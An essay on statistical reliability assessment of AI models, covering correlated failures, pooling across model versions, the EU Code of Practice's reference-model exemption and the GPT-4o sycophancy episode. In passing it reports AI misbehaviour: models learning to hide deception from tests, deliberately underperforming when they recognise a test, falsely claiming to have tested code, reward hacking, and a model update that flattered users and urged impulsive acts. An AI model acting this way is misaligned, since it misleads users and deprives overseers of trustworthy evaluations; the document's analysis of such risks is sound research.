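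In *Stochastic Models of Cascading Failures*, Swift (2008) models a system of two components that works as long as either one does. Each component starts with a failure rate of θ. When one fails, the other's rate doubles to 2θ. The rate stays at 2θ if the failure is causal, but returns to θ after a short critical time, δ, if the failure is cascading. Swift compares cascading failure to dominoes, where the second one falls almost immediately or not at all.

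The average time until the first failure is 1/(2θ) in every version of the model, so the versions differ only in how long the survivor lasts. The table uses a failure rate of 0.1 per year and a critical time of one month.

| Type of failure | Average life of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3/(2θ) | 15 years |
| Cascading | 1/θ + e^(−2θδ)/(2θ) | 14.9 years |
| Causal | 1/θ | 10 years |

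Lindley and Singpurwalla concluded that causal failures reduce reliability more than cascading ones, contrary to what network designers and operators commonly believe. In their model, this is because the extra strain from a causal failure never goes away.

The ranking depends on both kinds of failure raising the rate by the same amount. Swift's formula for larger jumps gives an average system life of 9.4 years if the first failure raises the survivor's rate 100-fold for a month, which is worse than a permanent doubling. Designers who worry about cascades may well be thinking of jumps that large.

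Teams of AI agents could fail in both ways. If one agent writes a false statement into notes that the others rely on, they are more likely to make errors until someone deletes the statement. This resembles a causal failure. Such failures happen one after another, so an operator may be able to step in after the first, whereas a shared fault can make every copy fail at once.

### Other reasons for distrusting failure rates

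Several analysts have argued that failure data is a poor guide to the risks of frontier AI, though none relies mainly on the argument that a model's copies share its faults.

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares AI developers with oil refineries. It gives only its author's own opinions. Engineers in established industries usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models of their equipment, while AI developers have benchmarks.

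The engineer also distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice during normal operation, from hidden ones. A flat tyre is evident, but a flat spare may go unnoticed until the driver needs it. Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them when it has an incentive to. Training the model to pass these tests may teach it to conceal deception, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. Recorded failures would fall whether the model had become more honest or better at hiding deception.

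The engineer's other reason is the size of the possible harm. In oil and gas, the highest risk that companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of killing one person. For the risk of human extinction from AI, the engineer uses the median estimate from a 2023 survey of AI experts, 5% to 10%, and argues that a mature industry would halt work immediately at that level of risk. The survey figure is based on opinions, so it can't replace the missing failure data. The engineer's case is stronger as an argument about the burden of proof, because mature industries don't begin operations they can't show to be safe enough.

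Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Dark Speculation*, that nobody can list the catastrophes whose probabilities analysts want to estimate. Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage people's livers, but they know what liver damage looks like. Frontier AI may cause harms that nobody has thought of. Analysts also tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

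They express total losses as X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N, where N is the number of harmful events and each Z is the loss from one of them. Case A is a long series of small losses, and case B is a single enormous one. An analyst could not estimate the size of the enormous loss from a record of small ones.

They propose that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already does something similar. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The proposed process would produce probabilities, but they would be judgments about imagined events, and it would be hard to check whether the underwriters are good at making them.

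Jackson and colleagues want better quantitative risk models. One of their criticisms of current models of AI risk is that most assume their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI system has a 10% chance of being able to do each one. The probability that it can carry out the whole attack is 1 in 100,000 if the five abilities are independent, but 1 in 10 if one underlying skill determines all five.

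Jackson and colleagues also point out that analysts normally check a risk model against what later happens. For catastrophic AI risks, this would mean waiting for the events the models are supposed to help people avoid.

### Insurers and simultaneous losses

The difference between case A and case B is a practical problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a $1 million claim. The expected cost is $1 million a year. If the claims are independent, a reserve of $5 million is enough in all but about six years in 10,000. The shortfall in those years is usually $1 million. If all 1,000 customers rely on the same model and it fails them all at once, the insurer owes $1 billion.

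Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's malfunctioning AI agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. He said they could not absorb a thousand losses at once from a failure further up the supply chain.

Some insurers have written this distinction into their policies. Tom's Hardware also reports that Chubb agreed to cover certain AI incidents but excluded events that could affect many customers at once. Chubb's guide for corporate buyers, *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, warns that an AI system may repeat one mistake across thousands of decisions or customers, and that losses may become more correlated.

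Reinsurers, which insure insurers, have the same worry on a larger scale. Gallagher Re argued in a white paper that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries, whereas a storm damages one region, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Global Reinsurance reported that the firm later added that current model evaluations do not assess whether failures would be correlated across many insured companies.

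Using several different models may not prevent shared failures either. Researchers at Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen distinguish concentration, where many companies depend on one provider or model, from correlation, where apparently separate systems fail alike because they share data, design or decision logic. They based their work on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026).

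Analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, however, argued that AI alone does not create the kinds of single point of failure that usually concern catastrophe modellers, according to *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, the Casualty Actuarial Society's report on one of its meetings. They still expect AI to make cyber incidents more frequent and more severe.

All of these are forecasts from companies that sell insurance or advice. Zurich's example of a shared technological failure, the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, did not directly involve AI. The exclusions are better evidence of what insurers believe than the warnings, because an insurer gives up business when it refuses to cover a risk.

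### What could replace a failure rate

If a clean record is weak evidence about a design, one alternative is to examine how the developer produced the design. For conventional software, reviewers can check the requirements, the design, the code and the tests. When Chu and colleagues classified the 45 most recent failures in their collection by cause, the largest group, 16, came from mistakes in the requirements. Typically, the requirements omitted a function that the software turned out to need. Tests that compare a program with its requirements can't find that kind of mistake, but a reviewer might.

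Design review works less well for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers produce a model by fitting its weights to data and have no complete blueprint of its internal logic. A reviewer can inspect the training data, training methods and test results, but can't read the design itself.

Touzet and colleagues also looked at how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations manage risk, and found that each combines firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. They recommend the same combination for AI, but acknowledge that firm guarantees are hard to give for systems nobody fully understands. They call for research into models whose safety developers can prove.

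In the meantime, an operator can put firm limits outside the model. A bank could use ordinary software to block any payment above $10,000 that no employee has approved. Even if every copy of the model attempted the same bad payment, the limit would cap each loss, and the bank would not need to know how likely the fault was. The blocking software can have faults too, but its design is different and much simpler. Such limits are less useful when the model's words are themselves harmful, as with bad medical advice, because no simple rule can identify every dangerous answer.

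Another option is staged release, in which a developer gives a new version to a small share of users first. If 1% of the copies in case B go into service early and the shared fault appears, 10,000 copies fail instead of a million. But the trial has to last long enough for the fault to appear. If one request in a million triggers the fault, a trial of three million requests has a 95% chance of exposing it. If only one request in a billion triggers it, the same trial has a 0.3% chance.

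The engineer writing for MIRI thinks none of this is adequate for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because nobody could contain a hostile one after building it. The engineer prefers an international agreement not to build superintelligence until people know how to do so safely.

### Shared faults still need triggers

People who treat each response as a trial can reasonably reply that a shared fault does nothing until something triggers it, and that assessors can sample the triggers. Chu and colleagues likewise describe a software failure as a dormant fault combined with the conditions that activate it. If users' requests vary, a shared fault can produce scattered failures, as in case A. Case B requires both a shared fault and copies that meet its trigger together.

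Sampling is very effective at detecting faults with common triggers. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a new version has a fault triggered by one request in 1,000. After 10,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure, that probability falls to about one in two million. But if only one request in ten million would trigger the fault, the same test leaves the probability at almost exactly 1%.

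A very rare trigger usually causes few failures, so missing it may not matter much. The dangerous faults are those whose triggers are rare during sampling and then become common, as with the heatwave that stops every pump with the wrong temperature setting. A model's trigger might be a particular date, a news event that leads millions of people to ask the same question, or a piece of text that attackers discover and share. A random sample of last month's requests would probably contain none of these, and testers could deliberately try only the ones they had thought of.

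Sampling also fails if nobody recognises the failures. In 31 of the 45 nuclear events that Chu and colleagues classified, the software kept running and produced wrong results that were not obvious. Some programs had failed under normal conditions as soon as they went into service, but nobody noticed for years. The trigger was present all along, so a larger sample of ordinary operation would not have helped unless someone had also checked the results.

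Even where sampling works, the assessor still needs a starting probability that the version has the fault, such as the 1% in the example. Examining more copies cannot provide it, because either all of them have the fault or none do. An assessor who wants to base that figure on experience has to count how many other versions had faults of the same kind.

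## The view that successive models form a population

A developer that has released 30 model versions has run its training process 30 times. If the versions came from broadly similar data, methods and tests, an assessor can treat each one as a draw from that process and use the number that had a serious fault to estimate a starting probability for the next version. In this comparison, the version corresponds to the pump and the developer's process corresponds to the factory.

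People who hold this view can still measure a version's failure rate from its responses and agree that all its copies share its faults. They add that versions made by the same process tend to resemble each other, so a fault found in several earlier versions is more likely to be in the next.

### Pooling in two stages

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem. One plant's pumps rarely have a long enough record to give a precise failure rate, and other plants use different pumps and maintain them differently. Pooling all the records as if the plants were identical makes the estimate look more precise than it is, but using only one plant's record discards most of the evidence.

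Kaplan's *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data* (1983) describes a compromise that uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, twice. The analyst first works out a generic distribution of failure rates and then adapts it to the particular machine. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2005) call two-stage models standard practice for nuclear plants, and give Germany's ZEDB project and Sweden's T-Book as examples.

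*Bayesian Analysis of Piping Leak Frequency Using OECD/NEA Data* applies one version to leaking pipes in US nuclear plants. Plant i has its own failure rate λᵢ, and the plants' rates come from a common distribution:

λᵢ ~ Gamma(α, β)

kᵢ ~ Poisson(λᵢTᵢ)

Here Tᵢ is the plant's exposure and kᵢ is its number of failures. In the first stage, records from a group of similar plants provide estimates of α and β. The spread of the distribution reflects differences in how the plants were built, operated and maintained. In the second stage, the analyst adds the record of the plant in question, with k failures over an exposure of T. The estimate of its failure rate becomes

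(α + k) / (β + T)

Suppose the first stage gives α = 2 and β = 1,000 pump-years, so the typical rate is 0.002 failures per pump-year. A new plant has one failure in its first 100 pump-years. Its raw rate is 0.01, but the two-stage estimate is 3/1,100, or about 0.0027, because 100 pump-years is weak evidence. If the plant later reached a total of 100 failures in 10,000 pump-years, the estimate would be about 0.0093, close to its raw rate of 0.01.

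The same method works for AI models if versions take the place of plants, but the first stage then depends on how many versions there are. Imagine that four versions show some minor misbehaviour at an average rate of 30 per 100,000 responses, with a standard deviation of 10 between versions. If the rates roughly follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction range for the next version is

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/m)

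where m is the number of versions, s is the standard deviation between them, and t is a multiplier that grows when m is small. With four versions, the range runs from 0 to about 66 per 100,000. With 20 versions and the same average and spread, it would run from about 9 to 51.

A million responses from each version are already enough to measure its failure rate to within a few cases per 100,000. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between versions, so collecting a billion responses from each would leave the range almost unchanged.

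### Thirty versions without a disaster

A handful of versions can give at least a rough forecast of common misbehaviour, but disasters are harder to forecast. Suppose 30 earlier versions have completed their service without causing a disaster, and each had the same independent chance p of causing one. Setting (1 − p)³⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of about 9.5% for the next version. Laplace's rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2), which treats every rate as equally likely at the start, gives 1/32, or about 3%.

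A billion independent responses from one version without a disaster would put that version's disaster rate below about three per billion responses, but they would count as only one observation in a population of versions. Showing that fewer than one version in 1,000 causes a disaster would take about 3,000 disaster-free versions, or 250 years at one release a month.

Laplace's figure also implies a 49% chance that at least one of the next 30 versions will cause a disaster. Few people would accept that forecast merely because the first 30 did not. Much of it comes from the starting assumption, which gives even the very first version a 50% chance of disaster. Other starting assumptions lead to very different results:

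| Starting estimate per version | Weight of that estimate | Estimate after 30 clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 2 versions | 1 in 32 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 versions | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 versions | 1 in 1,030 |

Thirty versions without a disaster are strong evidence against half of all versions causing one, but they do little to settle whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 4,000. Bunea and colleagues found a related weakness in the nuclear models, whose estimate for a plant is sensitive to what the analyst assumes about the common distribution before seeing any data.

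The calculation also treats the 30 versions as equally thorough trials, although some, such as GPT-5.1, were a developer's main model for only a few weeks. Developers hold back versions that do badly in testing, so the record covers versions that passed the tests used at the time. The record applies to the next version only if the developer keeps its tests at least as strict.

### When later models are more capable

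A steady rise in capability is a more basic problem, because exchangeability requires the order of the versions not to matter. Suppose three of the 30 versions caused a serious incident. Laplace's rule gives a 4/32 chance, or 12.5%, that the next one will too. If all three incidents came from the latest ten versions, using only those ten gives 4/12, or 33%. If all three came from the first ten, using only the latest 20, which had none, gives 1/22, or about 5%.

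An assessor can partly restore exchangeability by grouping similar versions. Versions that can run code unattended for hours might form one group, and versions that only answer questions another. Within a group, the order of the versions may no longer carry much information. Rasmussen's team also had to decide how closely to match its pumps and valves.

But closer matching leaves fewer examples. If ten of the 30 clean versions can work unattended, the 95% upper limit for that group is 26%. If only four of those ten have also had access to payment systems, the limit for those four is 53%. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, so at its release there were no earlier OpenAI models at that level to compare it with. Laplace's rule then gives 1/2, which is just the estimate it starts with before any data.

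Another approach is to keep all the versions and model the trend:

log[pᵥ / (1 − pᵥ)] = a + b × cᵥ + uᵥ

Here pᵥ is version v's chance of causing an incident, cᵥ is a measure of its capability, b is the strength of the trend, and uᵥ covers everything else that makes the version unusual. The assessor now has to treat only the leftover differences uᵥ as exchangeable, not the versions themselves. Kelly and Smith (2009), in *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment*, a course for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, listed population variability and time trends as separate topics, but an assessor has to model both at once for a series of AI models.

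This approach is hard to apply to disasters, the failures people care about most. If no version has caused one, an assessor can't tell from the record how the chance of a disaster changes with capability. The assessor could estimate the trend from near misses or milder failures, but would have to assume that disasters follow the same trend. The next model may also be more capable than any in the record, in which case the forecast extrapolates beyond the data.

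Developers can also train the next version not to have a known fault and add a test for it. A record of known faults may therefore overstate the chance that the same faults will return. Their ability to do this gives less reassurance about unnoticed faults, which developers can't deliberately fix.

### How many different designs there are

The 9.5% figure assumes that the 30 versions are independent trials of the process. But successive versions often share training data and methods, and sometimes whole components, so a mistake in any of these could affect them all. Models from competing developers may not be independent either, because developers train on much of the same public text and read the same research.

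One sign of this is that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. Two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. On the second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two had no publicly stated connection.

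Later studies found similar patterns on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models got the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts the correlation into an effective sample size. Its nine AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.391. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

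n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

which gives 2.18 independent votes for the nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

If the same correlation held between the outcomes of model versions, 30 versions would count as only about 2.4 independent ones. The upper limit for the next version would be roughly 71% instead of 9.5%. Adding versions would not help much, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

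This calculation shows how much correlation could matter, but nobody has measured how strongly disasters are correlated between versions. The studies count wrong answers to test items, and some items are hard for everyone or have a faulty answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared confident mistakes in a small exploratory sample of 46 questions. It lists flawed questions and shared training data as possible explanations.

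Mixing models from different developers reduces shared errors in only a limited way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models with downloadable weights from five families. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell whether each model treated a claim as true. The average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

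Their formula explains why the difference is so small. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance of a shared error from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other family is wrong 25% of the time instead, the chance rises back to 9.5%.

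Correlation between versions gives the population view some support. Records of old versions, like records of old pumps, are relevant to a new unit only because the units are alike. But 30 similar versions cover few of the designs that the process might produce.

### Equivalence rules in other industries

Regulators often use a simpler version of this reasoning. They ask whether a new product is close enough to one they have already accepted, instead of estimating a distribution from many earlier designs.

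The US Food and Drug Administration clears many medical devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use and either the same technological characteristics or differences that raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness. A cleared device can serve as the comparison for a later one, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

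French railway rules set a standard for the result instead. A new system must be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to comparable existing systems. "Globally" means that designers can accept more risk in one part if they reduce it elsewhere. A statistician might express this as a stated degree of confidence that a replacement fails no more often than the system it replaces.

Proven-in-use arguments rely on an item's own history. Under the industrial standard IEC 61508, engineers can cite a component's years of service as evidence that it has few dangerous design faults. They must also show that the new use resembles the old one and analyse any changes to the component. This kind of argument suits a valve controller that a company wants to install in a second factory. A new AI model is nearly the opposite case, because the users may stay the same while the design changes.

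### Safe reference models in the EU Code of Practice

The EU has written a rule of this kind for AI. The European Commission published its Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers the most advanced models.

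The second appendix of that chapter lets a developer compare a new model with a safe reference model. The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, such as large-scale cyberattacks, so a model can pass for one risk and not for another. An earlier model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before 10 July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received its Model Report, the document that explains the assessment.
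2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests:

1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
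2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant light-weight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer can ignore minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher. The differences to consider include propensities, which are a model's behavioural tendencies, as well as its capabilities and safeguards.

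Developers must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information about the reference model. A model that passes gets several exemptions:

| Duty | Effect of "similarly safe or safer" status |
|---|---|
| Tests by independent outside evaluators before release | The developer can skip them for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | The developer can withhold it for that risk |
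| A new Model Report every six months for the developer's most capable models | The developer can skip it if the status covers every risk it has identified |
| A public summary of the Model Report | The developer need not publish one |
| A public summary of the developer's safety framework | The developer need not publish one if all its models have the status |

The developer must still look for risks, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also explain in the Model Report how both models meet the criteria. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, illustrates how a company might apply the rule. Its imaginary developer runs lighter tests where a new model matches its reference, but fully assesses every other risk and watches for unexpected behaviour.

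If the reference model no longer qualifies, for example because an incident shows that its risks were unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete everything it had skipped for the new one. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT about six months after releasing it, so a new model could be in use for most of its service life before the deadline. A developer that no longer considers the new model's risks acceptable must act sooner, because other parts of the Code then require it to restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards.

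Under the first condition, a model that was on sale before July 2025 can be a reference even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, the drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of the time. But these three can't serve as references for a model that clearly beats them on the relevant benchmarks. The benchmark test therefore deals with the capability trend by allowing the comparison only when the new model is no more capable than the reference.

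The exemptions will mostly help developers whose new models are at or below a level they have already assessed, such as a cheaper model that matches last year's best. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called this a "pretty broad ranging clause" and one reason the Code focuses on the frontier.

Samwald and colleagues left open whether a model that used the exemptions counts as having completed the "full" assessment, and so whether it can serve as a reference for the next model. If it can, the Code has the same weakness as the rule for medical devices. If each of ten successive models were 2% more capable than the last, the tenth would be 22% more capable than the original reference.

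As of September 2026, the European Commission's website showed no amendment to the Code, though the drafters had asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

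Outsiders may find it hard to learn how often developers use the exemptions. A developer gives its justification to the AI Office, and the status itself removes the duty to publish a summary of the Model Report.

### What equal benchmark scores show

*Bench-2-CoP (2025)*, a study of whether benchmarks can show compliance with the Code, distinguishes what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it is likely to do (its propensities). The second of the Code's tests mostly concerns capabilities, which is enough for some risks. If the reference model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon and the new model has no more knowledge of biology, the new model probably can't help either, whatever its propensities.

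Equal scores are much weaker evidence about loss of control, another of the risks that every signatory must assess. Imagine two versions that each solve 80% of a set of programming tasks. The first falsely claims to have tested its code on one task in 100,000, and the second on one in 1,000. A benchmark that checks only the finished code would give them the same score. Even if a reviewer also checked every claim, the second version would have an 82% chance of making no false claims on a benchmark of 200 tasks.

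A lower score doesn't imply better behaviour either. A less capable model may make more careless mistakes, and a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it. Samwald and colleagues require developers to use testing methods that reduce the chance of such deception.

The third test does cover propensities, but only differences in them that the developer knows about or has reason to suspect. A developer that tests less will know of fewer differences. The required safety margin should make up for some of this, though the developer decides how wide to make it.

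Developers have similar freedom elsewhere in the Code. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that they don't have to disclose choices such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that differences in methods, baselines and report formats make it hard to compare biological evaluations between developers. Comparing two models from one company avoids some of that difficulty, but outsiders may be unable to check the comparison. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, and that similar practices are common across the industry.

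Independent evaluators with access to both models could look for differences in behaviour that the developer had missed. The Code normally requires a developer to bring in such evaluators, but not when the developer has concluded that the new model is similarly safe.

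## Whether copies of one model fail independently

People who count every response as a trial and people who count the whole model as one design disagree on a narrow question. Given the weights, are failures on different requests independent enough to count separately? For any two requests, independence would mean that

P(both fail | weights) = P(first fails | weights) × P(second fails | weights)

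Copies of a model can fail independently even though they share weights. If a million people toss identical copies of one bent coin, every toss has the same bias, but no toss affects another. Similarly, copies of a model all have the same faults, but their failures will be independent if requests arrive independently from a steady mix and each copy samples its output separately.

The equation does not hold when something other than the weights affects many requests together. For example, thousands of users might send the same prompt on one day, the developer might change a setting, a server might malfunction, or one copy might mislead another. How much this matters in practice depends on the size of these effects.

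### Clustered requests

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 prompts, 1,000 times each. They collect a million responses, but responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the million are worth fewer independent trials. For n trials in clusters of m, the effective sample size is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same cluster. The denominator is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the measured failure rate. If ρ is 0.1, the denominator is 100.9, and the million responses carry as much information as about 9,900 independent ones. The formula for the nine AI judges was the special case of a single cluster.

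For repeated prompts, ρ depends on how much the prompts differ in difficulty:

ρ = Var(q) / [p(1 − p)]

Here q is the probability of failure on a given prompt, and p is the average of q over all prompts. If a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, ρ = 1 and testers learn nothing new by repeating a prompt. ρ is 0 when the model fails 1% of the time on every prompt, and a repeat then gives testers as much information as a new prompt.

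| Test | Effective size, ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1,000 times each | 91,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 prompts, 10,000 times each | 99,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 prompts, 10 times each | 917,000 | 526,000 | 100,000 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.1, repeating each prompt ten times as often increases the effective sample size by less than 1%. Spreading the original million responses over 100,000 prompts increases the effective sample size by a factor of 53. Broadwater's repeated stress tests at temperature 0, with about 90 prompts sent 100 times each, would be equivalent to about 830 independent trials at that correlation.

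Clustering also weakens the evidence from a record with no failures. By the 3/n rule, a million independent responses without a failure put the failure rate below 3 per million. If clustering reduces these to 9,900 effective trials, the limit rises to about 300 per million. This second limit is only a rough guide, because the formula for effective trials describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures.

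Clusters can be much larger in live traffic. OpenAI's researchers graded only the last response in each conversation, which avoided clustering within conversations, but all the responses from one week may still share a server setting or a news story. Even a correlation of 0.0001 across a single cluster of a million responses reduces the effective sample size to about 9,900.

### When assuming independence is harmless

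An assessor rarely knows whether tests are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) worked out what an assessor who has some doubt about independence can conclude. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the worst conclusion consistent with the evidence and the few beliefs the assessor can defend.

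In their model, x is the probability that the software fails on a test, and λ is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in runs, and if it is smaller, failures and successes tend to alternate. The chance of n tests without a failure is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

With λ = x, this reduces to the usual (1 − x)ⁿ. With λ = 1, it is 1 − x, however many tests there are. In that case, software that fails on one demand in 10,000 could have a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

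Salako and Zhao found that doubts about negative correlation barely changed the assessor's confidence. Testers might create such correlation by placing very hard cases among easy ones, so that a success usually follows each failure. But a long run without failures is evidence against that pattern.

Any chance of positive correlation is more serious. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a companion paper by the same researchers, considers two assessors who need software to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Before testing, one is 75% sure that it fails at most once in 100,000, and the other is 70% sure that it has no faults. If each assessor sees a 5% chance of positive correlation, the paper's worst-case solution gives the following confidence that the software meets the requirement.

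| Tests without a failure | 75% prior, independence assumed | 75% prior, 5% doubt | 70% sure of no faults, 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% | 92% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% | 93% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 43% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | Less than 0.1% | 93% |

Assuming independence makes little difference for the first 10,000 tests. After that the columns diverge, and in the third column more good results eventually make the assessor less confident. Even good software that fails once in 100,000 demands would very probably fail at least once in a million tests, so a perfect record starts to suggest that the tests may have been unusually easy or that the checkers may have missed failures. The assessor in the last column doesn't lose confidence in this way, because fault-free software would also produce a perfect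 record.

Anyone assessing a language model probably cannot allow for the possibility that it has no faults. Salako and Zhao allow for that possibility in the software of simple nuclear protection systems, but not in self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning.

The collapse depends on the extreme possibility that λ is close to 1. When failures are rare, n clean tests count as roughly (1 − λ)n independent ones. If the assessor could show that λ is at most 0.9, so that runs of failures average no more than ten, a million clean tests would count as at least 100,000 independent ones. Confidence in the third column would then end at about 94% instead of near zero. Testers could gather some of the evidence needed for this by planting known failures among the responses and checking whether the graders catch them.

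A few failures can also help build confidence. In Salako and Zhao's self-driving example, an isolated failure is evidence that failures do not always come in endless runs, and confidence can eventually approach 100%. Consecutive failures require much more testing. The scattered cases of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 are also evidence against endless runs, but only for that one fault.

The model links only neighbouring tests and assumes a constant failure rate. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that it therefore cannot represent an update that suddenly changes the rate.

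### An update that reached everyone together

OpenAI released such an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

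ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode. If each copy had drifted independently, average behaviour across so many users would hardly have changed. Instead, within about a day, one update changed the behaviour of every copy that received it.

OpenAI's update was still far from the extreme case in which a shared fault makes every copy fail. OpenAI published no failure rate, but many requests, such as a question about a train timetable, give a model little opportunity to flatter the user. The update seems to have raised the failure rate for everyone, with individual failures still depending on what people asked.

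One could fairly defend counting responses as trials by saying that the update created a new model version, and that failures may have been independent within each version. But a failure record would then cover only the version it came from. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its release the previous May, and the average failure rate from the first eleven months would have been a poor forecast for the last weekend in April.

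The tests before release had mostly looked good. Users in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI's standard evaluations did not track sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive user feedback. It later concluded that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

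A bigger trial would not have fixed this, because if people rate flattery highly, a million ratings will be biased in the same direction as a thousand. This is the kind of faulty checking that Salako and Zhao had in mind, where tests pass together because nobody is measuring the failure.

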